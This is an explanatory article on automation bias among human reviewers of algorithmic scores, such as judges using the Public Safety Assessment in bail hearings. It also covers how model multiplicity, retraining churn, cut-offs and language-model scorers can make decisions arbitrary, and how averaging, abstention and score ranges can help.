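# Automation bias and arbitrary outcomes in decisions that rely on algorithmic scores

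## What automation bias and arbitrary decisions are

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves and to neglect evidence against it. Psychologists first studied it among pilots. It can arise wherever a court, welfare agency, hospital, lender, employer or university shows its staff an algorithmic score and leaves the final decision to them. These decisions can also be arbitrary, meaning that a person would have received a different answer if something irrelevant had been different. Both problems can occur in the same bail hearing.

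### A bail file from data to decision

At a first appearance hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to accept a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) from a newly arrested person or require cash bail. Researchers ran a randomised trial there of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool that dozens of US jurisdictions now provide to their judges, according to *Triage Score* (2026).

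The PSA uses nine factors, a person's age and eight items from their criminal record, to predict failure to appear in court, new criminal arrest and new violent criminal arrest, according to *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR). The tool gives each factor a weight, adds up the weights, and sorts the totals into six levels for the first two outcomes and into a "yes" or "no" for violence. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes this procedure in detail. The results are scores, which are numbers, grades or ranks that a model assigns to a person or case, usually as estimates of how likely some outcome is.

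A recommendation is an action that the system proposes. It comes from the county's Decision Making Framework, which is applied after the PSA score is calculated. APPR stresses that the score itself does not recommend release or detention. In cases not settled by an earlier rule, Dane County's framework recommended a signature bond if the scores for failure to appear and new arrest were both below 5, and cash bail otherwise. Five is therefore the cut-off, the score at which the recommended or actual treatment changes.

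Local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose that line by agreeing on a recommendation for each combination of scores, according to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022). Someone with identical scores may therefore receive a different recommendation in the next county. Dane County's choice is not a model for other counties, because APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) advises that a matrix of such recommendations should never include detention or financial conditions.

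A hypothetical arrestee scores 3 for failure to appear and 4 for new arrest, so the framework recommends a signature bond. If one more old conviction lifts the new-arrest total just past the boundary between levels 4 and 5, the framework recommends cash bail instead. The same conviction is also relevant for someone whose total is lower within level 4, but because of the cut-offs it might not change that person's recommendation.

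The judge then receives a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them, and may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The judge must also weigh factors outside the PSA, such as the arrestee's ties to the community. The judge is the reviewer here, meaning the person who sees the score or recommendation and has authority over the decision. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, such as a signature bond when the printout recommended cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) cautions that the judge's decision does not conclusively determine whether the arrestee goes free before trial.

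### Automation bias and its two errors

In 1996 Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined automation bias as a tendency to use a machine's prompts as a shortcut in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". A reviewer with this bias relies on the output instead of looking at the case. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) report in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* that researchers still use this definition widely.

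Two kinds of error can follow. An error of commission means following wrong automated advice. For example, the judge might follow the cash bail recommendation even after the defence lawyer points out that the printout lists a conviction belonging to another person of the same name. An error of omission means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The judge might overlook a serious threat to a witness described in the arresting officer's report because the violence flag reads "no". Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later linked errors of commission to the recommendations automated aids give and errors of omission to their alerts, and the bail printout provides both.

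Research on automation bias began in aviation, where designers had introduced automation to reduce human error. In the late 1990s Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots in simulated flights with modern electronic displays. The experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Yet when the warning system gave a false warning of fire, virtually all of them shut down an engine, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

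People also miss things without an aid, so a test of this sort cannot show how much the aid contributed. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, compared people with and without one. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights containing 100 events that called for a response. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid, and half had only their instruments. The aided students knew that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always right.

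The aid gave no prompt on six events, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 in the unaided group. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and only one student followed none. But over all 100 events the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68. Because the aid produced new errors even as it improved average performance, an average gain in accuracy is poor evidence that people are checking.

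Skitka could count these errors because the experimenters had inserted them. An office can do the same with a planted error, which is a case with a known wrong score added to a reviewer's workload to test whether the reviewer notices.

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and distinguished it from "disuse", the neglect of automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brought together automation bias and complacency, which researchers had usually treated separately. Complacency is a lapse in monitoring that occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

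In 2012 Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt published a systematic review of 74 studies, many of them from aviation and healthcare. Goddard, whose doctoral thesis contains the full version, described automation bias there as "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields". However, Goddard could pool only four studies, all of clinicians, and found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Few of the 74 studies were designed to measure the effect of inaccurate advice, and they rarely stated how reliable the system was. The review is therefore much stronger evidence that automation bias exists than for any general rate.

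### Aversion, justified reliance and simple error

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes it as resisting algorithms even when they demonstrably outperform human judgment. Both tendencies can appear in one task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets of the US Military Academy and members of the public identified aircraft with the help of a decision aid. The two samples followed incorrect advice at rates of 9.0% and 3.9%, and rejected correct advice at rates of 45.1% and 44.4%.

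Such figures need careful interpretation because the experimenters coded every rejection of correct advice as aversion and every acceptance of incorrect advice as automation bias, though a participant may simply have misjudged the aircraft. In four studies pooled by Goddard, clinicians who saw wrong advice decided wrongly in 231 of 427 cases (54%), while clinicians without any advice made the same kind of mistake in 172 of 407 cases (42%). Most of the wrong decisions in the advised group would probably have occurred anyway, and only the difference between the groups can count as an effect of the advice.

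A cleaner measure is the negative consultation, in which a person gives the right answer, sees the advice, and switches to a wrong one. This happened in 6% to 11% of cases in the studies Goddard found. In one of them, Friedman's 1999 study, clinicians gained the correct diagnosis after consulting the system in 12% of cases and lost it in 6%.

That net gain distinguishes justified reliance from automation bias. A reviewer who follows a better predictor will sometimes make a mistake as a result, and the mistake alone doesn't prove bias. Automation bias occurs when the reviewer neglects evidence against the output that they had or could easily have obtained. Skitka's students had accurate instruments in front of them, but a judge has no such instrument. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody will observe what the arrestee would have done on a signature bond, so a charge of automation bias has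 to rest on what the judge overlooked in the file.

Automation bias also differs from a preference for machines over people. Kazim and Tomlinson discuss three Dutch experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, with 2,854 participants in total, about decisions such as whether to renew a teacher's contract. Participants saw a numerical prediction of each teacher's performance and were no more likely to follow it when they believed an algorithm, rather than a human expert, had produced it. This is evidence against special deference to algorithms in that setting, but participants may still have given the number too much weight regardless of its source.

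### Four senses of "arbitrary"

People may call a decision arbitrary because it was unpredictable, so nobody could plan around it, or because no rule bound the official, who decided each case as they saw fit. A fixed scoring formula is less open to either criticism because it always gives the same inputs the same score.

A decision can follow a rule and still lack reasons. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness in machine learning, draws on the work of Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman and gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The coach may apply the rule consistently, and any runner could learn it, but sneaker colour does nothing to help the team win.

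Finally, a decision can depend on an irrelevant difference. Two applicants who are alike in everything that matters may receive different answers because they applied on different days or their files went to different officials. The Dane County trial is an unusually clear example, because court staff gave the judge the PSA printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. This was a sound way to measure the printout's effect. But whenever the printout changed a decision, the arrestee's outcome depended on a digit that was irrelevant to the case, even if the printout itself contained good reasons for the decision.

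From here on, "arbitrary" means both lacking reasons and depending on an irrelevant difference. The two are connected because, if an outcome depended on a single digit, nobody can give the arrestee a reason why it went one way and not the other. Whether such a decision also wrongs the arrestee is a separate moral question.

### Equal groups, arbitrary cases

Arbitrariness in this sense differs from group bias, which is treating one group worse than another. A decision can be both arbitrary and biased when the irrelevant difference is race or sex. In other cases, comparing groups will not reveal the arbitrariness. In an invented example, a county can buy either of two models, and each produces the figures below for two groups of 100 arrestees.

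| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court if released | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Receive a cash bail recommendation | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Would appear, but receive a cash bail recommendation | 15 of 60 (25%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Would miss court, but receive a signature bond recommendation | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Would miss court, among those with a cash bail recommendation | 30 of 45 (67%) | 30 of 45 (67%) |
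| Correct recommendations overall | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Receive the opposite recommendation from the other model | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The groups and the models fare equally on every measure, but the models make mistakes about different people. If the county had bought the other product, 30 arrestees in each group would have received the opposite recommendation. Standard fairness measures miss this difference because they compare rates, and a rate stays the same when two people within a group exchange places. Researchers call the existence of equally accurate but conflicting models "model multiplicity".

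### When a score makes a decision arbitrary

A score makes a decision arbitrary only if two conditions hold. First, the score must vary without a good reason, for instance because someone chose one of two equally good models or made a clerical mistake in the record. Second, that variation must change the reviewer's decision. If a judge would have ordered a signature bond whichever recommendation was on the printout, the variation has no effect on the arrestee.

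Algorithmic sensitivity measures the second condition. It is the change in the chance of a favourable decision when the reviewer sees a more favourable score for the same person:

sensitivity = P(favourable decision | more favourable score) − P(favourable decision | less favourable score)

Suppose that recommending a signature bond instead of cash bail raises the chance of a signature bond by 20 percentage points in every case, and that no judge reacts against the advice. The two models disagree on 30 arrestees in each group, and for about six of those 30, the outcome would depend on which model the county bought. If judges always followed the recommendation, the outcome would depend on the choice of model for all 30.

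A judge's decisions can be highly sensitive to a score without automation bias. If a model predicts missed hearings better than a judge can, a careful judge has good reason to follow it, even though the decisions will then reflect arbitrary variation in the scores as well as useful information. A judge who ignores every score avoids that variation but loses the information. Those decisions may still be arbitrary because an equally consistent colleague might weigh the same file differently.

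## Why equally accurate models score the same person differently

In the invented county, two equally accurate models gave opposite recommendations for 30 of every 100 arrestees. This happens because a machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases, and developers can usually fit it in many ways that work about equally well. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) describes every decision in building a model as a fork, where another choice might have led to similar accuracy but different predictions.

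### Where the variation enters

A lender that wants to score loan applicants must first choose a target, the outcome that the score predicts. The target might be any late payment within a year, or a loan that the borrower never repays. An applicant who often pays late but always pays would score badly if the target were late payment and well if it were failure to repay.

The same choice of target arises in criminal justice. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that has supported decisions about parole and prison conditions in Catalonia since 2009. RisCanvi predicts whether a released person will return to prison to serve a new sentence. Other tools, such as COMPAS in the United States, predict re-arrest, which includes people who are never convicted. Comparing accuracy cannot show which target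 is better, because each model's accuracy is measured against a different outcome. The choice of target therefore needs its own justification, and Black and colleagues leave it out of their definition of multiplicity.

The lender then picks the features, the facts about each applicant that enter the formula. Income and years in the same job often rise together, so a model that uses one may be about as accurate as a model that uses the other. Someone with a high income in a new job would score well only under the model that uses income.

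The past loans used to fit the model are a sample. A different sample would slightly change the weights and some applicants' scores.

Many fitting methods also use random numbers, for example to set the starting weights of a neural network. The seed is the number that starts the random sequence, and nobody has a reason to prefer seed 42 to seed 1. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) isolated the seed's effect by training medical-imaging models in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) varied the seed in language models that flag toxic posts.

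When the lender retrains the model on new data, all of these choices come up again. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) study "predictive churn", or predictions that flip between the old version and the new one. Churn can occur even if the update improves overall performance, so the lender might refuse an applicant in March and accept the same file in April. According to *Exploring Predictive Arbitrariness as Unfairness via Predictive Multiplicity and Predictive Churn*, multiplicity at one moment and churn are distinct kinds of arbitrariness, so a test for the first does not replace a test for the second.

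Finally, the records may contain errors. If a clerk enters two missed payments instead of one, the same model will give the applicant a different score. Only one model is involved, so this is not multiplicity, but the difference is just as irrelevant to whether the applicant will repay. Errors in the training records can affect everyone's score. Singh and Castillo explain that some people return to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence, which does not count as reoffending. Staff who label past cases by hand must apply complex legal rules to spot this, and they sometimes make mistakes.

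Some of this variation is there for good reasons. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) distinguish intentional choices, made for a known effect, from conventional choices, made out of habit or convenience, and arbitrary choices, such as the seed. A lender that removes postcodes to avoid penalising a neighbourhood can defend the refusals that result. If refusals result from keeping the default settings of a popular software package, the lender can explain where they came from but cannot defend them in the same way. It is still unclear how much each step contributes, and Ganesh (2026) notes in *From Decisions to Multiplicity* that researchers know far less about the effects of data preparation and updates than about those of training.

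### Measuring disagreement

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced the standard measures. They start from a baseline model, the one an institution would normally deploy, and a small tolerance ε. The near-optimal set contains every model of the chosen type whose error rate is at most ε above the baseline's:

near-optimal set = all models h with error(h) ≤ error(baseline) + ε

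The tolerance is there because a model that does slightly worse on past cases may do better on new ones. Researchers also call the set of models within this tolerance the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime.

Two measures describe the conflicts within the set:

- **Ambiguity** is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set disagrees with the baseline.
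- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of people on whom any single model in the set disagrees with the baseline.

Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction depends on the choice of model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the institution swapped its model for one competitor. Marx and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 cases in four blocks of 25 and four models, each wrong about a different block. Any two models disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. But for each case, at least one competitor disagrees with the institution's model, so ambiguity is 100%.

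These definitions apply to yes-or-no predictions. For risk scores, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts a conflict when two models' estimates for a person differ by at least a chosen amount.

Accuracy limits disagreement only loosely. Suppose two models each make a yes-or-no prediction for 1,000 applicants, and each is right about 900 of them. The models agree when both are right. They also agree when both are wrong, because only one wrong answer is possible. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong:

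disagreements = 100 + 100 − 2 × (applicants about whom both are wrong)

If both models are wrong about the same 100 people, they never disagree. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 200 people. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong about roughly 10 people and disagree on 180. By the same reasoning, discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, a general limit that Marx and colleagues prove.

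Lockfisch and colleagues cite a more precise rule for models that differ only in their seed. Two such models will disagree about as often as a single model is wrong, provided the models' combined predictions are well calibrated, meaning that predictions with 70% support are right about 70% of the time. In the example, the two models would disagree on about 100 applicants.

### How often real models disagree

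The measured rates vary widely:

| Study | Prediction | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | Re-arrest, COMPAS data | All linear models within 1 percentage point of the best | Ambiguity 44%, discrepancy 17% |
| Marx and colleagues | Re-arrest or missed court dates, eight datasets | Same | Ambiguity 4% to 53% |
| Singh and Castillo | Return to prison, Catalonia | 78 scoring rules of similar accuracy | Two random rules disagree on 9% of people; about 30% of people receive conflicting predictions |
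| Lockfisch and colleagues | Diagnosis from five kinds of medical image | 50 models per group, different seeds | 1.2% to 50% of cases receive conflicting predictions |
| Gomez and colleagues | Toxic text | Language models with different seeds | About 30% of statements receive conflicting predictions |

The amount of conflict researchers find between models depends partly on how they search. Marx and colleagues looked for the worst case by checking, for each person, whether any sufficiently accurate linear model would give the opposite prediction. When they fitted 1,100 models to the COMPAS data by varying ordinary settings, measured ambiguity fell from 44% to 10% and discrepancy from 17% to 7%. Finding little conflict among a few models therefore doesn't show that conflict is rare.

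The Catalan result shows that disagreement can also be much lower than the theoretical limit. Singh and Castillo's basic scoring rule was wrong about 35% of the people released in the test year, so equally accurate rules could have disagreed about many of them. But two rules from their pool disagreed on only 9% of people, even though the rules gave quite different weights to the same features. The rules mostly made the same mistakes, so agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. Singh and Castillo suggest that one reason for the low disagreement is that they accepted only rules that had similar error rates across groups and never lowered a person's risk for a worse record.

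Conflicting predictions can also affect some groups more than others. In data on violent re-arrest, Marx and colleagues found that 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people could receive a different prediction from a similarly accurate model.

### What cut-offs and rankings do to small differences

As in the bail example, a small change in a score can reverse the outcome near a cut-off. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70, and each score is the candidate's true score (the average they would receive from all equally good models) plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. One candidate has a true score of 68 and another has 72.

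If the errors follow a normal distribution, the weaker candidate needs an error of at least +2, or 0.4 standard deviations, to pass. This happens 34% of the time. The stronger candidate fails with an error below −2, which is equally likely. If the errors are independent, the weaker candidate passes while the stronger fails about 12% of the time (0.34 × 0.34). The employer gets the intended result, in which only the stronger candidate passes, 43% of the time. In the remaining 45%, both pass or both fail.

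A candidate with a true score of 85 has only about a 0.1% chance of failing. Singh and Castillo found the same pattern in Catalonia, where the rules gave different results mainly for people close to the cut-off. An employer with limited time has to draw a line somewhere, and a real difference of four points may be a good reason to prefer one candidate, but the employer cannot reliably detect that difference from a single score.

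Rankings cause a similar problem, even without a fixed cut-off. If the employer has one interview slot and picks the higher score, the weaker candidate wins whenever the two errors differ by more than four points in that candidate's favor, which happens 29% of the time. A ranking also exposes people to errors in other people's scores. Someone whose own score is right can lose the slot because a rival's is six points too high.

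### Language models as scorers

Employers, teachers and complaint departments increasingly ask a general-purpose language model for a score or decision instead of training their own model. They still have to choose a model, a version and the wording of the request (the prompt). The result can depend on these choices, on how the person being assessed writes and on when they run the model.

The simplest test of a model's consistency is to run it repeatedly on the same input. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each answer. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Marks can still vary at temperature 0. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that when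 DeepSeek-V3.2 repeatedly marked 60 physics essays at that setting, only about 10% of the marks were identical across runs, though marks for structured questions were nearly stable. The model's essay rankings were similar from run to run (correlation of about 0.85) but barely matched the human ranking (about 0.1).

An applicant's wording can change the decision even when the facts stay the same. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) told two language models to rewrite complaints about US financial firms in 36 styles while keeping every fact. The styles varied with the supposed writer's age, location, education and social status. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about payment 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites altered facts, but decisions still differed among the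 rewrites in which two independent AI auditors found no material change.

Differences between groups were much smaller in Priest's study. On new complaints, payment rates differed between groups by at most half a percentage point, so comparing groups would have missed most of the problem, as in the invented county. The systems were sensitive to the facts, responding 49 to 387 times more strongly to relevant changes in them than to style.

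Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, found far more instability when small open models scored synthetic CVs. Changing the length, structure, style or layout of a CV, but not the qualifications, altered 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates. These figures include changes between a tie and a preference, so they overstate how often the winner became the loser. The model that was best at identifying the stronger candidate still changed 29.6% of its comparisons. Another model was most affected by simulated layout damage, like that caused when software extracts text from a document.

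The wording of the institution's prompt has a similar effect. In a test of loan approval, *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) found that the prompt's phrasing accounted for much of the variation in some models' decisions. The decisions of two larger Gemma models depended mostly on the applicant.

When a model compares candidates side by side, their order affects its choice. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, asked four open-weight models to pick the stronger of two CVs. All four picked the stronger CV more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage and found that whoever came first had an advantage as large as any demographic effect they measured. Because the direction differs between systems,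 an employer cannot apply a standard correction, but it can test its own system in both orders or have the model score each candidate separately.

Even with separate scoring, the result depends on which model is used. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points. Yet across the study, every model's marks correlated with human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, so this common test of quality barely distinguished the models. Replacing a model with its successor shifted the marks by up to 133 points. With a fixed pass mark, a shift of that size could change the result for many students even if their ranking hardly changed.

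CV scores have the same problem. For each of their four models, Roy and colleagues calculated the score that best separated the CVs the model would shortlist from those it would reject. These scores ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100, so an employer that changes models but keeps the same cut-off may be applying a different standard. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored CVs higher on average than GPT-5.2, and that the models it compared showed limited agreement on the final judgment.

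Many of these experiments used small or older models, and the strongest systems of late 2026 may be more stable. But even if each model gave the same score every time for the same input, the institution would still have to choose between models that use the scale differently.

### The objection that accuracy is enough

An institution could respond that it owes applicants only an accurate model. Every model makes mistakes, and any choice of model will disadvantage someone. Black and colleagues report a similar argument by the legal scholar Pauline Kim that nobody is entitled to one particular model over an equally accurate alternative.

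Greater accuracy also limits how often models can disagree. Two models that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of people. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger network for retinal scans, average accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points, and the share of scans on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 points. Black and colleagues had warned that more complex models might disagree more even as accuracy improves. Lockfisch and colleagues mostly did not find this. Disagreement fell where the larger network was clearly more accurate and changed little elsewhere.

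However, accuracy does not determine which model to choose from the near-optimal set. If a lender refuses an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted, the lender cannot justify the refusal by pointing to accuracy. Choosing the model with the best test result does not solve this, because small differences in test results are partly luck. Lockfisch and colleagues compared 20 groups of 50 models and could statistically distinguish only two models from the best in their group. That test was cautious, and a second test that compared the models case by case distinguished more of them. Even so, every group contained models that the researchers could not distinguish from the best.

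A second criterion may not settle the choice between equally accurate models. Marx and colleagues looked for the COMPAS model with the smallest racial gap in accuracy and found 102 competitors within 1% of the best on that criterion too. An institution can still choose for good reasons, such as simplicity or fairness, but it has to supply them itself.

### Averaging, abstaining and reporting a range

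Averaging several models' scores reduces the errors that the models don't share. If the errors are independent, the average of four scores has half the standard deviation of a single score. In the interview example, the standard deviation falls from 5 to 2.5, and the weaker candidate's chance of passing falls from 34% to 21%. The chance that only the weaker candidate passes falls from 12% to about 4%.

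Errors that the models share remain. Sunkavalli found that repeated marking by the same language model made its marks more consistent but no more accurate. Comparing the model's marks with human marks on a small set of essays and correcting for the difference helped much more. In the worst case, this reduced the share of essays that a model wrongly failed from 56% to 10%.

Reducing the variation in scores does not always make decisions much more consistent. Priest averaged the results for three standardised versions of each complaint, which made scores about a fifth less variable but reduced disagreement about payments by less than one percentage point. Averaging also has practical drawbacks. Singh and Castillo point out that a combined model is harder to interpret, and Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, argue that training many versions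 of a large hiring model may be too expensive.

Singh and Castillo propose that prisons instead give each person the lowest risk score that any model in the pool produces. They base this policy on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. On people released in 2019, it had higher balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy rates for people who did and did not return to prison) than averaging the models or picking one at random for each person. Compared with the basic scoring rule, it reduced false alarms from 43% to 28% of those who stayed out of prison, but increased missed cases from 17% to 31% of those who returned.

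The policy suited the Catalan data because most people do not return to prison and the training data omitted many recently released people who had not returned. It may do worse elsewhere. When places are scarce, an institution could also use a lottery. Black and colleagues distinguish a lottery from an arbitrary choice because someone has deliberately decided to leave the outcome to chance.

An institution can also abstain, which means withholding the score when the models disagree and sending the case to a person. Lockfisch and colleagues tested groups of two, five and ten models that gave a diagnosis only if all members agreed. In most tests, two such groups agreed with each other more often than two single models did, and their diagnoses were more accurate. However, some patients received no diagnosis from the system. Abstention also cannot catch errors that all the models share, and on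 chest X-rays the groups still agreed on some wrong diagnoses.

People may still have to decide many cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* explains that if an institution abstains whenever any near-optimal model gives a different prediction, the abstention rate equals the ambiguity. For the COMPAS data, that would be 44% of people. Another approach, which requires less computation, is to train one extra model on a resampled version of the data and flag the cases where the two models' predictions differ. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that, on chemistry data, this predicted which results would flip after retraining better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

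The institution can report a range alongside the score. Marx and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting multiplicity in the same way as test error. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes measures for individual cases, such as how often pairs of models disagree about one person. If near-optimal models score an applicant between 64 and 74 and the cut-off is 70, the reviewer can see that the recommendation depends on the choice of model. If the range is 78 to 83, all of those models place the applicant above the cut-off. The range will be too narrow if the developer tried only a few similar models. It also doesn't show which score to believe, so the reviewer still has to look in the file for evidence that the models did not use.

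## Why reviewers defer to a score

Two reviewers can approve the same wrong score for different reasons. One has too many files to read any of them closely. The other has read the file and doubts the score, but fears the consequences of overriding it. The office's records show the same approval in both cases, but a smaller caseload would help only the overworked reviewer. Researchers have studied five main causes of deference: divided attention, the influence of a number seen first, the effort of checking, trust after a run of correct outputs, and fear of blame.

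### Divided attention

People are worse at watching a machine when they have other work to do. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system's reliability stayed constant noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose system's reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, both groups were good at noticing failures, so they had the skill to catch them.

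In an office, the task competing for a reviewer's attention is often the next file. Suppose a benefits officer has six hours for 120 files, and reading one properly takes 15 minutes. The officer can read 24 files and has to decide the other 96 largely on the score. Even a conscientious officer may use the score to choose which 24 to read. Files with reassuring scores then go unread, which makes errors of omission more likely.

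*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a slide presentation by the economist Joshua Gans, considers an institution whose staff judge less well as each person oversees more settings. Past some point, the machine has the real authority, even though a person is formally in charge. The argument is theoretical and gives an agency no figure for how many files a reviewer can handle before this happens.

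### The number seen first

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on an initial suggestion. A judge who would have put an arrestee's risk at 20% might settle on 35% after seeing a score of 50%. Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who reads the whole file, because the reviewer starts from the score and adjusts it instead of forming a separate estimate.

The best evidence comes from experiments that vary only when people see algorithmic advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, cite two, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen and by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues. People followed the advice more when they saw it at the start than when they saw it after making a provisional judgment. The advice contained the same information in both cases, so its content cannot explain the difference. However, part of the difference could come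 from people's reluctance to change an answer they have already committed to.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a way to measure the pull of a number on one person. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, both on their own and with an AI's prediction. The researchers calculated:

reliance = |final − own estimate| ÷ (|final − own estimate| + |final − AI prediction|)

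Someone who first estimates 20%, sees an AI's prediction of 40% and settles on 35% has a reliance of 15 ÷ (15 + 5) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the person kept their own estimate, and 1 means they adopted the prediction.

Relying heavily on an accurate prediction is harmless, so the researchers measured automation bias by counting negative consultations. In this study, a negative consultation occurs when someone's estimate moves from the correct side of a 25% mark to the wrong side after they see a wrong prediction. For example, if the true figure is 22%, a move from 20% to 35% counts as a negative consultation.

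Overload makes anchoring worse. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people anchored more strongly on AI suggestions when they had less time to decide.

### The effort of checking

Reviewers can usually agree with a score in one click, but disagreeing takes more work. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the values themselves and made some of them wrong. Participants marked each value as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one.

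The participants who had to type a replacement corrected fewer values and accepted more wrong ones. But they also rejected fewer correct values, so their accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% in the other group. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. An office that requires a written reason for every override but none for an approval creates a similar imbalance, which may also discourage both justified and mistaken overrides.

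A simple calculation shows when checking is worth the effort. A reviewer who weighs costs and benefits checks a score only if

error rate × chance of detection × value of a correction > cost of checking

Suppose a reviewer who checks has a 0.5 chance of detecting an error, a correction is worth 10, and checking takes effort worth 0.2. The reviewer should then check only if the system is wrong more than 4% of the time. At a 10% error rate, a check is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 on average, but at 2% it is worth only 0.1, which is less than the effort it takes.

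A more accurate system can therefore get less scrutiny, and sometimes the loss of scrutiny outweighs the gain in accuracy. Suppose a developer cuts the error rate from 5% to 3.5%. Reviewers checked the old system because each check was worth 0.25, enough to justify the effort. They caught half of its 50 errors per 1,000 cases, leaving 25. With the new system, each check is worth 0.175, too little to justify the effort, so reviewers don't check and all 35 errors remain. A larger improvement, to 2%, would leave 20 errors even if nobody checked, fewer than the original 25.

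Reviewers catch some kinds of mistakes more often than others. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of slips such as a wrong digit, but only 31% of mistakes that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. With the same cost and value as before, checking for slips is worthwhile if they affect more than 2.4% of outputs, while checking for the subtler mistakes is worthwhile only if they affect more than 6.5%.

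The reviewer does the work of checking, but the applicant gains most from a correction. If the reviewer cares about only 2 of the 10 units of value, the break-even error rate rises from 4% to 20%, so the reviewer will not check even the system that is wrong 10% of the time.

#### The recruiter experiment

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modelled the same problem and tested it on 181 professional recruiters. In the model, a recruiter sees a machine's signal about a candidate and can either follow it or investigate to find out the truth. Investigating takes effort, so the recruiter does it only if the signal leaves enough doubt. For example, if the effort counts as a loss of 0.1 and a correct decision as a gain of 1, the recruiter investigates when the chance that the candidate is good is between 10% and 90%.

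In this model, a perfect machine does no harm, and neither does a useless one if the recruiter starts out with enough doubt to always investigate. Errors occur in between, when the signal is sometimes wrong but good enough that the recruiter stops investigating. Investigation always reveals the truth in the model, though Dell’Acqua argues that a similar dip in performance would appear if effort only improved accuracy.

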